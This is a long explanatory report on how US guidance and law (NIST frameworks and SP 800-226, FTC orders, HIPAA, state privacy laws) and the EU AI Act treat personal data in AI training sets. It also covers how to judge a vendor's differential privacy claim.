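Version 1.0 of the framework is still current, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these is part of the privacy characteristic, but NIST could still change that text, and it has not published the revision. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as voluntary and lists the Generative AI Profile without any notice of withdrawal, although in January 2025 President Trump revoked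 the executive order that had called for the profile. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its AI topic page, last edited on 30 September 2026, still links to the framework.

The Privacy Framework is a separate and more general tool for any organisation that handles data about people. Version 1.0 dates from January 2020. In a draft of version 1.1, NIST (2025) defines privacy risk in terms of the problems people might experience at any stage from the collection of their data to its disposal. These include embarrassment, discrimination, financial loss and physical harm. An organisation using the framework compares its current practices with the ones it wants and works on the gaps. NIST writes in the draft that autonomy and dignity "are not fixed, quantifiable constructs", which helps to explain why the framework sets no numerical threshold.

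The draft's new section on AI lists risks that include biased decisions and deepfakes, according to JD Supra's *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI* (2025). NIST (2025) promised the final version for the end of that year, but NIST (2026) described it as "coming soon in 2026". It had not appeared by 5 November 2026, according to *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1*, a guide from the compliance software company Centraleyes. Version 1.0 is therefore still the version to use.

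### How voluntary guidance acquires force

Some states give a legal defence to companies that follow NIST guidance. Tennessee's privacy law, in force since July 2025, does so if a company's written privacy programme reasonably conforms to the Privacy Framework. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. The Texas law mostly bans deliberate misuse of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm, so this defence will rarely apply to leaked training data.

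Guidance can also shape what courts and regulators regard as reasonable care. In its alert *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that NIST's draft profile on AI cybersecurity could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and plaintiffs. The privacy guidance might become one too, though it would be a weak benchmark because it leaves every threshold to the developer.

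The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has more direct power under the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can take action if a company falsely tells customers that its model is "privacy-enhanced" or "anonymous", even though no law requires the company to make such a claim.

The Everalbum case shows how far the remedy can go. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them, and switched it on by default. The company later told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. According to the FTC, this was true only for users in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the European Union. For everyone else the feature stayed on until April 2019, and they could not turn it off.

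Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with faces from public datasets to develop face recognition technology, some of which it sold to business customers. It had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them until at least October 2019.

Everalbum settled in January 2021, and the FTC made the order final that May. The company paid no fine. It had to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, and the numerical face profiles it had made without users' express consent. It also had to delete every model and algorithm developed with the users' photos or videos.

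The FTC made Everalbum delete its models because of how the company had obtained and used the data, and did not allege that the models had revealed anyone's face. Training with differential privacy would therefore probably not have prevented the order, however small the ε. The FTC has since ordered other companies to delete models, including WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022, over children's data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops. Such orders may become rarer, because the AI Action Plan calls for a review of past FTC orders and for changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

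### When US law treats data as de-identified

HIPAA, the federal law on health information, comes closest to setting a legal test of re-identification risk. Its Privacy Rule binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. The rule stops applying to records once they are de-identified, and a hospital can de-identify them in two ways.

The simpler way is to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, most location details and all dates more precise than a year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. It doesn't have to estimate the risk of identification.

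The alternative is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, said in 2012 guidance that no single number defines "very small" and that experts need no particular degree or certificate. An expert may rely on differential privacy, although the rule doesn't name it.

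An expert who did so would have to connect two different questions. Differential privacy limits how confident an attacker can become that a particular person's record was in the training data. HIPAA's test is whether someone could identify a patient from the information. A low ε is good evidence that this would be hard, because the model barely depends on any one patient's record. But the rule was written for datasets, and neither its text nor the 2012 guidance explains how to apply the test to a model's weights.

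California's privacy law treats data as de-identified if nobody could reasonably use them to infer information about a particular consumer or link them to that person. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep them that way, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract. Virginia's definition is similar, and both closely follow a test the FTC proposed in 2012. Neither sets a numerical limit or mentions differential privacy. The contract requirement is hard to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can attach licence terms but can't easily enforce them.

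### Changes in 2025 and 2026 that affect training data

California has gone furthest in treating AI models as something that may contain personal data. Since January 2025, its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. A model that reproduces a customer's private messages may therefore contain personal information under that law. The woman's CV is a harder case because California excludes much of what people make public themselves.

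Other changes mostly require disclosure and paperwork. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI offered to Californians have had to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. California regulations that took effect the same month require businesses to assess the risks before using personal information to train certain systems, such as those that make significant decisions about people. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models.

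A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts foreign access to bulk sensitive data about Americans, particularly from China and Russia. In one of the rule's examples, selling a restricted buyer access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on counts as a prohibited transfer of that data. The rule allows some other transactions under security conditions, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists differential privacy among the acceptable safeguards for them. This is one of the few binding US regimes to name the technique. CISA gives no value for ε, but asks for enough noise to prevent anyone from reconstructing the data.

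| Text | Force | Sets a number? | Names differential privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Voluntary | No | Not in its privacy passage; the Playbook does |
| Generative AI Profile | Voluntary; supports a defence in Texas | No | Yes, as one option |
| Privacy Framework 1.0 | Voluntary; supports a defence in Tennessee | No | Not among its listed outcomes |
| FTC Act | Binding on most businesses | No | No |
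| HIPAA expert determination | Binding on hospitals and insurers | No, only "very small" | No |
| California and Virginia definitions | Binding on larger businesses | No | No |
| CISA's security requirements | Binding for certain foreign dealings | No | Yes, as one option |

### A hospital that fine-tunes on patient notes

Suppose a US hospital fine-tunes Llama 3 on 10,000 patients' notes, much as Li and colleagues did at Yale, to help its doctors with diagnosis. Under the framework, the hospital would first describe the setting. The notes contain names and rare conditions, many passages recur because doctors copy text from earlier notes into new ones, and only hospital staff will use the model.

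The hospital would next minimise the data by removing identifiers and repeated passages. HIPAA may not require this, because a hospital can often use identified notes without patients' permission for its own treatment and quality improvement, though for quality improvement it should use no more than it needs. Removing identifiers would still be prudent, but it wouldn't be enough on its own, because automatic tools miss some of them, as the Yale study found, and other sensitive details aren't on HIPAA's list of identifiers.

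DP-SGD with each patient as the unit of privacy would limit what the model could retain from the details that were missed. NIST's guidance doesn't require the hospital to use it, and a small hospital might reasonably decline if the noise made the model miss rare diseases. Without it, the hospital would need other evidence, such as the results of extraction and membership inference attacks. Keeping the original model for comparison, as NIST advises, would help. If the fine-tuned version completes a patient's name with her diagnosis and the original Llama 3 doesn't, the hospital has good reason to suspect that the detail came from its notes.

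A hospital should also consider what patients expected when they gave their information. The Generative AI Profile suggests letting human subjects withdraw consent to present or future use of their data. If a patient objects after training, the hospital can remove her notes from the next version of the model, but the current weights still reflect them. A strong differential privacy guarantee means her influence on those weights is small. But ε does not measure her control over her data, so it can't show whether the hospital has respected her wishes.

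The hospital would be the first to assess all this, since NIST doesn't inspect or certify AI systems under the framework. NIST does recommend that the assessors include independent outsiders or internal experts who were not front-line developers, so the hospital should not rely only on the team that built the model.

If patient details leaked, the Department of Health and Human Services would ask whether the hospital had complied with HIPAA. If the hospital wanted to release the weights as de-identified, it could hire an expert to assess the risk of patients being identified, and the expert would have to treat anyone with an internet connection as an anticipated recipient. The FTC could act against a software company that sold the model with false claims of anonymity, but the FTC Act generally doesn't cover nonprofits, which run many US hospitals. California's privacy law also applies only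 to for-profit businesses, and both it and Virginia's largely exempt patient records covered by HIPAA.

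## How NIST says to evaluate a differential privacy claim

NIST explains how to evaluate claims such as "our model is differentially private with ε = 8" in Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published in final form on 6 March 2025. NIST's AI framework gives buyers little help in judging such claims. Near and colleagues wrote the guide for policymakers and business owners as well as engineers, and following it is voluntary. It is meant to help a customer evaluate, for example, a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify anyone in a database.

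### From executive order to final text

According to NIST, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the agency 365 days to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, including those for AI. A draft came out that December. The final version appeared about four months after the deadline and six weeks after President Trump revoked the order.

Revoking Biden's order ended the instruction to write the guide but didn't stop NIST from publishing it. The agency had issued privacy guidance for years without such an order, and the draft was already public. In a second order, Trump told agencies to review their work under Biden's order and drop whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American AI. The guide probably survived because a voluntary guide to checking mathematical claims doesn't obviously conflict with that policy. In its email announcing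 the draft, NIST presented the guide as a response to Biden's order. It left the order out of the March 2025 announcement but still credits it in the abstract on its website.

Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist and coauthor, said that the changes to the draft made the language more precise. For example, the abstract's description of what differential privacy measures changed from "privacy risk to individuals" to "privacy loss to entities". The new wording is more accurate because ε limits how much a result depends on someone's data and doesn't give the probability that the person will be harmed. The protected entity could also be a household or a single transaction rather than one person.

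### The top of the pyramid: ε and the unit of privacy

Near and colleagues arrange what an evaluator has to check in a "differential privacy pyramid", which they introduced in the draft and kept in the final version. In the draft, ε is at the top and the unit of privacy is just below it. The algorithm and its correctness are in the middle, along with accuracy and bias. The lower layers cover the ways people can query the data, the threat model, side channels, security and access control. The base is the exposure of data during collection. Each layer's protection depends on all the layers below it.

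In the draft, Near and colleagues report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less "provides strong real-world privacy in most cases". They say that many deployments use values above 1 and up to 20, and that in experiments, values towards the upper end did not always give meaningful privacy. But the effect depends heavily on the situation, they say, and larger values may still protect people in some cases. They list large values of ε as a privacy hazard, their term for a common pitfall, and the choice of ε as an open question. When the final version came out, Howarth also said that there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness.

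The 2020 US census shows why a large ε is hard to interpret. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61, with δ at one in ten billion, for the population counts that states use to redraw voting districts. Taken alone, these figures don't rule out an attack that succeeds almost every time with a 1% false alarm rate. But the Bureau had calculated its guarantee in another variant of differential privacy and then converted it. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) analyzed the original guarantee and found that, at a 1% false alarm rate, it limits attacks as tightly as pure differential privacy with ε = 4.25. This caps an attack's success rate at about 70%, which is still a loose limit but much tighter than the published figures imply.

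The conversion loses information because the original guarantee limits attacks at every false alarm rate, and a single pair of ε and δ keeps only part of that guarantee. Terada and colleagues cite the final NIST text both for this problem and for the drawback of solving it by having vendors report the whole curve, which is harder for buyers to read and compare than one number.

The guide distinguishes between using a person and using an event as the unit of privacy. NIST defines an event as a single transaction or row of data. Near and colleagues use a coffee stand's sales of pumpkin spice lattes as their running example. An event-level guarantee would hide whether a customer bought a latte on a particular morning, but it would do much less to hide that she bought one every day for a month.

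The draft therefore warns against comparing guarantees by ε alone when δ or the unit of privacy differs. Guarantees stated in different variants of differential privacy can be compared after converting them to the same variant, though the census case shows how much conversion can distort the comparison.

### The middle: algorithms, accuracy and bias

A proof covers an algorithm as written on paper, but the software may not match it. Near and colleagues compare implementing differential privacy to implementing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommend existing libraries over new code. In 2012 the computer scientist Ilya Mironov showed that software could leak private information even when its formula was correct. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so some noisy answers are possible for one true value but not for its neighbour, and the last digits of an answer could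 reveal what the noise was supposed to hide. Similarly, if a programmer using DP-SGD clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each patient's gradient, the software would still print an ε, but the proof would no longer apply.

Bias is another hazard in this layer, because the same amount of noise distorts a small group's count proportionally more than a large group's. If a city publishes counts with ε = 1, using the standard noise for a single count, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is less than 0.1% of the count for a group of 2,000 residents, but about 12% for a group of 12. The draft illustrates this with population counts by race in one Massachusetts census district, at ε = 1 and ε = 10.

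Correcting noisy results can introduce new errors. Noise sometimes makes a small count negative. If an agency changes every negative count to zero, its totals will tend to be too high because it has removed errors in only one direction. These errors do not weaken the privacy guarantee, but a buyer who checks only ε could end up with a private model that works badly for minorities.

### The base: trust, security and data collection

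The threat model states who is assumed to be trustworthy and who might be an attacker. In the central model, one organisation collects everyone's raw data and adds noise to the results, so people must trust that organisation. In the local model, each person adds noise to their own data before sharing it, as in the coin-flip survey on drug use. DP-SGD on hospital notes normally follows the central model. A guarantee with ε = 1 then protects a patient from people who use the trained model, but not from the staff who run the training.

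Side channels are ways information can escape other than through the official output. If a database takes noticeably longer to answer when a certain patient's record is present, an attacker who times the response can learn that the record is there, even though the noise in the answer hides it. The privacy proof remains valid for the answer but doesn't cover the timing.

Security and data collection are at the bottom because everything above depends on them. Near and colleagues write that theft of the raw data would "completely nullify" any guarantee for the dataset, and they advise organisations to store sensitive data securely or not at all. Data can also leak on the way to the server, for instance when a hospital emails its notes to a contractor.

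The draft also warns about combining differentially private releases with ones that aren't. Suppose a clinic publishes a differentially private model and a weekly count of its patients with HIV. If the exact count rises from 12 to 13 in the week a man first visits, his neighbour may guess why. The model's ε is unchanged, but it doesn't cover the count.

### What the guide says about machine learning and synthetic data

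The guide covers machine learning but focuses more on statistics. In the draft, the main text has about a page on machine learning and several on counts, sums and averages. Near and colleagues explain DP-SGD in an appendix. In their discussion of bias, they also plot the accuracy of a classifier trained on census data at different values of ε. A separate section covers unstructured data such as free text.

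Most of the pyramid applies to language models with little change. The unit of privacy is the hardest part to apply, because a scraped web page, unlike a row in a sales table, doesn't clearly belong to one person or event. A developer who trains on such pages can promise to protect each page without knowing how many pages any one person appears on.

Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble real ones. The draft shows how to make them from a marginal distribution, which is a table of how often each value occurs. The coffee stand could count its customers by age group and drink, add noise to each count, and turn the noisy counts into probabilities. A computer then draws invented customers from those probabilities. By the post-processing property, the stand can generate as many of them as it likes without further privacy loss. The protection comes from the noise in the counts, not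 from the customers being invented. A generator trained without noise can memorise a real record and reproduce it as a "synthetic" one.

### A vendor's claim of ε = 8

Suppose a vendor offers hospitals a model fine-tuned on the notes of 10,000 patients and describes it as "differentially private with ε = 8". That figure alone establishes very little. Even if δ is zero, a guarantee of ε = 8 allows a membership inference attack that wrongly flags 1% of people whose notes were not used to correctly flag up to 99.97% of the patients.

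If the vendor adds that δ is 0.00001 and supplies the full calculation, the upper limit on the attack's success may be much lower. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and a long training run often protects records about as well as a single release with Gaussian noise. Under that approximation, the formulas in Terada and colleagues' paper limit the attack's success to about 25%, provided all of a patient's notes count as one unit.

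The vendor might instead answer that the unit is one sequence of text, and that a typical patient's notes fill 30 sequences. The reported ε would still be 8, but by group privacy the patient's own ε could be as high as 30 × 8 = 240, which is too large to rule anything out.

A vendor can also report a lower ε by choosing a larger δ. With δ at 0.001 instead of 0.00001, the same training run would have an ε of about 6. Terada and colleagues warn that a reader who looks only at ε may mistake the lower value for better protection.

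A buyer can use the pyramid as a list of questions. The two columns on the right show two sets of answers, and a seller could truthfully claim an ε of 8 with either set.

| Question for the vendor | An answer that gives ε = 8 some weight | An answer that leaves it nearly empty |
|---|---|---|
| What is δ, and can we see the full calculation? | 0.00001, and here is the curve | 0.001, and the calculation is confidential |
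| What is the unit of privacy? | All of one patient's notes | One sequence of text |
| What does the total include? | Every trial run and every released version | The final run only |
| Which data went through the private training? | All the patient notes | Some of them; an earlier stage used the rest without noise |
| Who wrote the training code, and who has tested it? | A widely used library, with outside testing | Our own engineers, with no testing |
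| How accurate is the model for small groups of patients? | Results for each group | One average for everyone |
| Who can see the raw notes? | A few named hospital staff | Our staff and two contractors |
| What else have you released from the same notes? | Nothing | Exact statistics every month |

Some answers matter more than others. A poor answer on the unit or on the total can be enough to make ε meaningless. If contractors can read the raw notes, the guarantee against users of the model still holds, but the patients face a separate risk that ε doesn't measure. Even if every answer is good, the vendor couldn't honestly say that re-identifying a patient is impossible, because ε = 8 limits an attacker's gain without reducing it to zero.

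Specialists want much the same information. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses expert interviews to design a label for differential privacy, similar to a nutrition label. The label covers nine kinds of information, including the unit of privacy, the deployment model, the algorithm's settings and the results of practical privacy tests. Eight experts singled out ε as directly affecting the guarantee, but only three stressed what δ means for the worst case. A hospital buyer is even less likely to ask about δ.

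### Whether there should be a pass mark

NIST does not certify products against SP 800-226 and sets no maximum for ε. A vendor can therefore sell a model with ε = 50 and say that it "followed NIST guidance", as long as it discloses the figure. The guide also contains little about testing. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, note that NIST's publications discuss audits of differential privacy but don't explain how to show that a test can detect the leaks it is meant to find.

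In the draft, Near and colleagues called the guide a first step towards a standard, which "should prescribe parameter settings or solutions" for all the hazards. Others could then build tools to check systems against the standard and certify those that pass. Near and colleagues thought certification especially important because the guarantees are hard to explain to non-experts. A hospital manager, for example, could look for a certificate without understanding δ.

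The main argument for a fixed threshold is that, without one, anybody who adds a little noise can use the label "differentially private". *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) raises the concern that companies could use the label to imply a guarantee that means little when ε is large. It calls for a precise definition of when ε is small enough to demonstrate privacy, though it questions whether any value other than 0 has a clear interpretation. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set values for ε.

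The case against a threshold is that ε means different things in different settings. Under a limit of 1, a model that protects single sentences at ε = 0.9 would pass and one that protects each patient's whole file at ε = 2 would fail, although the second may well protect patients better. A limit would also encourage vendors to choose smaller units of protection and larger values of δ. It could keep useful medical models off the market even if no realistic attack on them works, because ε is an upper bound on the leak and the true leak may be much smaller.

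These objections count heavily against a limit on ε alone, but much less against one that also fixes the unit, δ and what the total must include. Such a limit could differ between sectors. A regulator might work backwards from the harm, for instance by deciding that an attacker who thinks there is a 1% chance that a man attended an addiction clinic should never be able to raise that belief above 5%. With pure differential privacy, this requires an ε of at most about 1.65. A regulator could reasonably accept a higher ε for the coffee stand. Someone would still have to choose the 5% by judging patients' interests, because it can't be derived mathematically.

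### A registry of deployments

Companies can also learn from the values of epsilon that others have chosen. *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* (2019), by Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan, proposed an "Epsilon Registry" for this purpose, a public collection of information about real deployments. The current registries derive from that paper.

For some years, the closest thing to a registry of differential privacy deployments was a list on the blog of Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) describe the list as trusted but dependent on a single maintainer and missing much of what a reader needs to understand a deployment. In 2024 the start-up Oblivious built a first prototype of a registry. OpenDP, an open-source project led from Harvard,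 then developed a more detailed format and filled it with 21 real deployments, as it recounts in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*. It put the registry online in September 2025.

That month NIST published a draft proposal to host such a registry, with a public working group to maintain it, and took comments until 5 December. OpenDP's version had more than 30 entries by mid-December, according to *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the proposal. Slides from February 2026, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, give a target of around August 2026 for NIST's launch. In March, OpenDP reported that the group was still revising the proposal in response to comments. The September 2025 draft is the only version listed on co-author Salil Vadhan's publications page.

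A buyer could use the registry to check whether ε = 8 is unusual for a given kind of product and unit. But under the plan in the February slides, editors check that an entry is complete and don't evaluate the quality of the deployment.

Altman and colleagues hope that comparison will encourage companies to strengthen their protections. They also note that the few published figures are already becoming de facto benchmarks for engineers. These benchmarks could harm patients as easily as help them. If most entries report a high ε, the next vendor can defend its own as normal practice, even if no one has shown that the earlier deployments protected the people in their data.

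## What the EU AI Act requires for personal data in training sets

The EU's AI Act leaves most questions about personal data to the GDPR. Under Article 2(7), EU data protection law covers any personal data that a company processes in connection with the Act, and the Act does not affect the GDPR except in two provisions. Article 4a allows developers to use special categories of data to find and correct bias. Article 59 allows them, under strict conditions, to reuse personal data to build certain public-interest systems in a regulatory sandbox, which is a test environment that a public authority supervises.

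The GDPR therefore determines whether a developer may train on the woman's CV. A developer could meet every duty in the AI Act and still break the law by using the CV. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) attributes this division to the laws' different purposes, since the AI Act is a product safety regulation while the GDPR directly protects fundamental rights.

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, who uses the system. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama 3 for its own doctors could be both a provider and a deployer under the AI Act, and also a controller under the GDPR.

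The Act does ban one way of collecting personal data. Since February 2025, companies may not use AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The ban doesn't cover general image collections such as CommonPool, which contains millions of unblurred faces, because they weren't built to recognise people.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems and rewrote the exception for finding bias. Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council endorsed it on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). It has been in force since 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

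### Data quality, documentation and attacks on high-risk systems

A tool that sorts CVs is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment. A diagnosis model is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. Three of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern training data.

Article 10, on data governance, requires the provider to keep track of where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them. If the CVs came from job sites, the provider would have to note that people posted them to find work. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them.

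Article 10 mainly protects the people who will be subject to the system's decisions, not the people in the training set. It can even lead a provider to collect more personal data. If a hiring tool was trained on few CVs from applicants over 60, the obvious remedy is to collect more. A model trained on a dataset that meets all of the article's criteria could still output applicants' addresses, because the article does not limit memorisation.

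Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this must include the training methods, the origin and main characteristics of the datasets, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and its cybersecurity measures. A provider that used DP-SGD would naturally record this under training methods, along with ε, δ and the unit of privacy. But Annex IV doesn't require those figures, and a provider that trained without any privacy technique can complete the same documentation. The authorities can see the documentation on request, but the public can't. Under the AI Omnibus, small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form.

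Article 15 comes closest to covering the risks that differential privacy addresses. It requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against "confidentiality attacks". The Act doesn't define the term, but extraction and membership inference fit its ordinary meaning, and Recital 76 gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. DP-SGD would directly defend against such attacks. But a provider could argue that limiting access and filtering replies is enough, since Article 15 doesn't prescribe a method or set a maximum success rate for attacks.

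Article 15 also concerns attacks by unauthorised outsiders. On a narrow reading, it does not cover leaks that happen in ordinary use, such as when a recruiter types an applicant's name into a hiring tool they have paid for and receives a stranger's home address. The GDPR would still apply to these leaks.

The AI Omnibus made two changes that may reduce what providers must do under these articles. Products that meet certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, now count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 whether to limit some of the AI Act's high-risk requirements for products such as medical devices. It may limit them only where that sector's law already gives equal or better protection.

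A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model usually can't inspect that model's training data, and it's unclear how far Article 10 applies to that data. Article 25(4) helps a little by requiring the start-up and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the start-up needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release their models under an open-source licence.

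### What developers of general-purpose models must disclose

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested the model. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the data, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources. Providers must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

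Every provider, including those with open-source models, must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025 that sorts the data by source: public datasets, licensed datasets, scraped websites, data from the provider's own users, and synthetic data. For scraped material, the provider lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it took, though smaller companies can give a shorter list.

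The woman with the CV would learn little from such a summary, because her personal website is far too small to make the list. If the provider names a public dataset, she could search it for her page, but she still wouldn't know whether the provider had filtered the page out. The template also groups content by source, not by whether it identifies anyone. California's disclosure law, by contrast, requires developers to state whether their data include personal information.

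Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but none on personal data. The documentation form in the transparency chapter does cover methods for detecting unsuitable data sources, including personal data that the provider would be processing unlawfully. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Leaks of training data are not among the four risks it singles out for every provider of such models to assess, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

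The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Personal data do not seem to be the Commission's main concern so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, the companies' security practices and reports that new models are harder to monitor.

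### Using sensitive data to find bias

To find out whether a hiring tool discriminates by ethnic origin, its provider needs to know the ethnic origin of some applicants. Suppose the tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 200 of 1,000 from another. Without the group labels, the provider would see only that the tool shortlisted a quarter of all applicants. But ethnic origin is one of the GDPR's special categories of personal data, so the provider needs an exception to use it.

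Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it with a new Article 4a, open to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The proposal would also lower the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk providers and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported a wider exception in principle. Using sensitive data creates risks for the people whose data they are, they reasoned, but undetected bias can harm everyone the system later assesses, and no list of high-risk systems can be complete. Their objections were to the details:

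- The standard should remain strict necessity, for high-risk systems and all others.
- For systems that are not high-risk, the exception should cover only cases where the harm from bias would be serious enough to justify using such data.
- A recital should give examples of systems of this kind, since the Commission had given none.
- The text should make clear whether the wider group had a duty to look for bias or only permission to do so.
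- Data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of this use of data.

Lawmakers accepted much of this, as the final text shows.

| | Original Article 10(5) | Commission's proposal | Article 4a as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
| Standard for high-risk providers | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
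| Standard for everyone else | No exception | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |
| Biases covered for everyone else | No exception | Not clearly limited | Those likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination |
| Duty for everyone else to look for bias | No | Unclear | No |

Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. The adopted article covers only certain kinds of bias but doesn't require the likely harm to be especially serious. It also doesn't name a supervisor, so the role of the data protection authorities follows from the GDPR and Article 2(7).

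The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the law "weakens or complicates" the safeguards for special categories. The wording of the standard doesn't support this, because it still requires strict necessity, but the exception's wider scope gives some grounds for concern. Far more companies can now use the exception, and Article 4a doesn't require any of them to notify a regulator first. Each company judges for itself whether the data are strictly necessary.

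The exception covers only finding and correcting bias. A hospital can't use it to train a diagnosis model on health records, because that training needs a separate justification under the GDPR. The exception is already available, although providers of high-risk systems don't have to look for bias until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Parliament and Council wanted providers to be able to prepare.

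### Six conditions, and what would meet them

A company that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions, which the AI Omnibus carried over from the old article:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. There are technical limits on reusing the data, and "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, including pseudonymisation".
3. Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the company documents who has it.
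4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its GDPR records explain why it needed these data and why no others would do.

Pseudonymisation is the only privacy measure named in the second condition. It is unclear whether "state-of-the-art" measures also include differential privacy, and the answer may depend on what the company does with the data.

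The case for differential privacy is fairly strong when the data is used only to measure bias. In the hiring example, the company could add noise at ε = 1 to the two shortlist counts before showing them to anyone outside the team. The noise would typically change each count by one or two people, which is too little to obscure a gap between 300 and 200 but could hide bias affecting a very small group. The company's analysts would still see the original data, so the third condition also matters.

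The fourth and fifth conditions become harder to meet if the company corrects the bias by retraining the model on data that include ethnic origin. The company can delete the dataset, but any data the model memorised will stay in its weights and go to anyone who receives them. A strong differential privacy guarantee for each applicant would be good evidence that deleting the dataset removed nearly all trace of any one person's ethnic origin. Article 4a doesn't mention memorisation, so it is unclear whether a regulator would count memorised data as data the company still holds.

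Under the first condition, a company that already has synthetic applicant records good enough to reveal the bias cannot use the real ones. But creating realistic synthetic records requires processing real ones, and a company that does this itself needs a legal justification for that step too. Article 4a might provide one if the company makes the synthetic data solely to test for bias and then deletes the originals.

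Given the sixth condition, a smaller company that wants to rely on Article 4a would be wise to record its reasons, even if the EU relaxes the GDPR's record-keeping rules. On 24 November 2026, Parliament approved a separate package that would free many mid-sized companies from keeping GDPR records of low-risk processing, Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The Council still has to approve it.

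### The technologies in Recital 69

The Act's recitals explain the law but don't create duties. Recital 69 states that the GDPR's principles of data minimisation and data protection by design apply throughout an AI system's life. It lists anonymisation and encryption as measures providers may use to comply, along with technology that brings the algorithm to the data, so that nobody has to copy the raw data or send them to another party.

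The last of these describes federated learning. Of the three, only anonymising the records before training limits what the finished model reveals, and free text is hard to anonymise thoroughly, as the Yale notes showed.

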